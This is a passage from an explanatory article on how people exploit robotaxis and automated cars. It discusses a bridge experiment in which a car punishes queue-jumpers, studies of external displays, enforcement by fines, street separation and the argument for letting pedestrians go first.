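1. The participant's car and an automated car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whichever starts closer has priority, and each participant starts closer in half of the 20 rounds.
2. The participant earns 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds taken to cross.
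3. If the participant drives onto the bridge out of turn, the automated car backs off to avoid a collision.
4. For the 18 people in the control group, that is the end of the matter. For the other 37, the car honks as it backs off, and in the next round it goes first and crawls over the bridge, honking all the way, until the participant can earn no more than 2 cents. This takes about 18 seconds.
5. If the participant then respects the car's priority, the car goes back to cooperating.

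About 15% of each group never took the car's turn. Of those who did, all 16 in the control group did it again, whereas 14 of the 31 who had been punished (45%) never took its turn again. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. One participant in the control group explained that the other car was "completely submissive". Only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the group that faced punishment, so most of the people who exploited the car knew they were being unfair and carried on.

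Only the punishing car used its horn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of being honked at. Cooper and colleagues added the horn because participants otherwise didn't understand why the car was behaving as it did. In the survey afterwards, people mostly mentioned the delay, which suggests that the delay mattered more than the horn.

Much of what made the punishment work would be missing on a street. In the paper's game, going first was worth about 12 cents and waiting about 10, so a participant gained 2 cents by jumping the queue and lost at least 8 in the next round. At those stakes, the threat deters a calculating player only if punishment follows more than a quarter of the time. In the game it always followed, within seconds. A real driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi may not meet another until the next day, and that car would have to recognise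 him and be in a position to hold him up. Even then, he would probably think the car was stuck and not realise it was punishing him.

The punishment would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. The robotaxi's passenger would have to wait out the 18 seconds, along with everyone queuing behind. The software could mistake a misunderstanding for an offence, as it might have with the family that waved a Waymo on and then crossed in front of it, and punish people who had tried to be polite. Participants were playing for small sums, with no risk of a crash and nobody watching. A real driver who was blocked on purpose might ram the car or get out.

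The amount of computation is a further obstacle. The researchers reduced the bridge to four positions for each car and ten decisions for each player, and had the cars take turns to move. Even this simplified game had a tree of 2.6 million positions. They note that when players move simultaneously or chance plays a part, as in traffic, the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a fast general method.

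### Signs and lights on the car

External displays are most useful for preventing misunderstandings. If the car had shown the family at the kerb whether it was waiting or about to go, they might not have had to jump back onto the pavement. The displays have a less welcome effect on people who take advantage of driverless cars.

In *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025), 32 people crossed a virtual two-lane street in Shanghai, wearing headsets that tracked their gaze. In one scenario, an automated car approached at 7 metres a second, began braking 15 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian, while a human-driven car came the other way. Without a display on the automated car, people started crossing an average of 6.90 seconds after they first looked at it. When the car showed "WALK" from 25 metres away, the average was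 5.44 seconds.

The car took about 6 seconds to stop. Participants who looked at it from the start typically waited for it to stop if it had no display, but set off just before it stopped if it had one. Participants also rated their attention to the surrounding traffic lower with the display (6.25 out of 10, against 7.31 without it). This is worrying because the display gave no information about the human driver in the other lane.

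In the other scenario, the automated car drove straight through. People stopped to let it pass after 2.96 seconds with a "DON'T WALK" sign that came on at 25 metres and 3.04 seconds without it, a difference far smaller than the variation between participants. Most people can see without a sign that a car isn't slowing down. The sign made people feel safer, but they also looked at the automated car more often and tended to cross with less time to spare around the human-driven car.

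The researchers' own design shows a message only when the software judges that both parties are holding back or both are about to go. With it, people started crossing in front of the yielding car after 4.79 seconds, and they paid almost as much attention to traffic as they did with no display. They also stopped sooner for the car that didn't yield, after 2.17 seconds, although the sign came on in only 17 of 32 trials. Timing seems to matter at least as much as wording. Because the study tested just 32 people, using a headset, the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

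A car that displays "WALK" removes the doubt holding back someone inclined to take advantage of it. Dutch cyclists surveyed by Vlakveld and colleagues likewise slowed for far fewer automated cars when the cars displayed "GO". A "DON'T WALK" sign could deter people only as long as they believed it. Someone who ignores the sign and finds that the car brakes anyway learns that it will stop regardless, and a company can't make the sign credible unless it is willing to hit someone.

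Displays may also have the least effect on the people most likely to break the rules. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Study on the Impact of eHMI*, surveyed 895 cyclists in China online and asked what they would do in three situations, each with and without a text display on the automated car:

- turning left in front of an oncoming car
- passing a parked car whose door might open
- riding beside a lane in which one automated car accelerates past another

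Cyclists who said they often broke traffic rules were less inclined to signal, slow down or move over. Beside the parked car and in front of the oncoming one, the link was somewhat stronger when the car had a display, and in the third situation it was the same. Lin and Liu suspect that these riders trust their own judgement more than a sign. (Several of the paper's tables omit the minus signs that its text requires, so the direction of the link rests on the text.)

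The survey is weak evidence of how displays affect behaviour on a street because it recorded only what cyclists said they would do. The paper analyses which kinds of cyclist gave which answers, but does not report whether the average answer changed when a display was present. The results also raise a question of fairness, because better-educated cyclists were more likely to say they would slow down or move over beside a parked car with a display, and younger cyclists responded better than older ones when following a car. Young children and blind people cannot read text displays, and a "WALK" meant for one pedestrian can mislead another who is about to step out in front of a different car.

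### Enforcement

The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that cities will have to replace the fear of being hit with another deterrent. One option is automatic fines. Robotaxis already film the street, so they could record people who obstruct them, and software could identify the offenders by number plate or face and issue the fines.

The idea has some experimental support, since the police officer in the pizza-delivery game made people much less likely to step out. But the newsletter predicts that no Western city will adopt automatic fines for pedestrians, and recent laws have moved the other way. Virginia decriminalised jaywalking in 2020, Denver and California in 2023, and New York City in 2024. *The Waymo Problem*, a flyingpenguin blog post hostile to the company, says that evidence of racial bias in police citations helped pass California's law.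 Camera enforcement might be less biased than police stops, but the cameras would film everyone who walked past.

Fines for drivers are more practical. Cars have number plates, and failing to yield at a stop sign is already an offence, so a city would need no new rule to act on a robotaxi's video. But fines would miss much of the exploitation, because it is legal. Most of the drivers who cut in ahead of Waymo's test cars were pulling away from them, and few police officers would write a ticket for that. Fining people for crossing in front of a robotaxi would also be hard to justify if the robotaxi could drive through their crosswalk without being fined. When Bindley's article appeared, Californian police still couldn't cite a car without a driver, though the law was about to change.

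### Separating traffic

A city can also keep people and robotaxis apart. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes main roads reserved for automated vehicles, with kerbs, bollards or fences, and crossings only at set points. Neighbourhoods between them would have slow streets that everyone shares, a pattern it says Barcelona is already building. Separation doesn't rely on good behaviour, so it works equally well whether people are impatient, curious or confused. But it is expensive, takes decades in an existing city and, as a reader of the newsletter objected, can leave pedestrians with fences and footbridges.

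Smaller measures can also help. Fowler suggested a flashing beacon at his crosswalk, which pedestrians could use to show human drivers and robotaxis that they want to cross. Lin and Liu recommend protected cycle lanes, signals that give cyclists a head start at junctions, and raised crossings in 30 km/h zones. A kerb beside a cycle lane would also keep robotaxis from pulling into it to drop off passengers, so cyclists would benefit even if nobody had been exploiting the cars. Signals alone are less dependable, as the trade-fair visitors showed when they crossed on red in front of a shuttle.

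### Letting people on foot go first

The remaining option is to do nothing and let pedestrians make the cars yield. The newsletter rejects this, but the case for it is stronger than the word "exploit" suggests.

People who defend stepping out in front of driverless cars can argue that pedestrians on most streets wait because a car could kill them, which is a poor reason to give drivers priority. The word "jaywalking" owes much to the car industry, which in the 1920s promoted the idea that people on foot were to blame for getting hit, as flyingpenguin recounts. If software removes the danger, older people can cross at their own pace and children can reach the park without a detour to the lights. Drivers and passengers lose a few seconds each time, as pedestrians have for a century. Many robotaxis drive empty, so pedestrians are often waiting for a car with no one in it. Slower traffic is also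 quieter, and its crashes are less deadly. On this view, what a robotaxi company calls exploitation is a fairer way to share the street.

A Slashdot reader described a Waymo that sat at a three-way stop for at least five minutes while a crowd crossed to a car park, leaving five or six cars stuck. Another reader asked why the few people in the cars should go before the many on foot. The total delay could be similar either way. If nine people in the cars each waited five minutes, they lost 45 minutes between them. Holding back a crowd of 200 for 15 seconds to let the cars out would have delayed the crowd by a total of 50 minutes.

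The newsletter replies that small delays add up. If everyone crosses wherever they like, buses and ambulances get stuck behind stopped robotaxis, deliveries cost more, and people who have to get to work or collect a child suffer most. Cyclists may stop checking before they merge, and delivery drivers may double-park in front of a robotaxi because it has no driver to complain. The newsletter offers no measurements to support this forecast, but delays to ambulances are a serious objection on main roads.

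Letting pedestrians take advantage of driverless cars is also dangerous while most cars still have human drivers, because people may start to behave the same way around those. The case for allowing it is therefore strongest on narrow streets where every vehicle already moves slowly and a bus or ambulance can take another route. The case doesn't extend to motorists who cut in front of driverless cars, because they gain time at the expense of other people in cars and don't make walking any easier.

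The newsletter instead proposes making it shameful to exploit the cars, as it now is to smoke in a restaurant. It suggests loud alarms, or a remote operator telling offenders over a loudspeaker to step away. Silent disapproval did little in the pizza-delivery game, but a norm that took decades to form might do more. An alarm set off by someone who had innocently misjudged the car's speed would humiliate them, and would probably not make the cars more popular.
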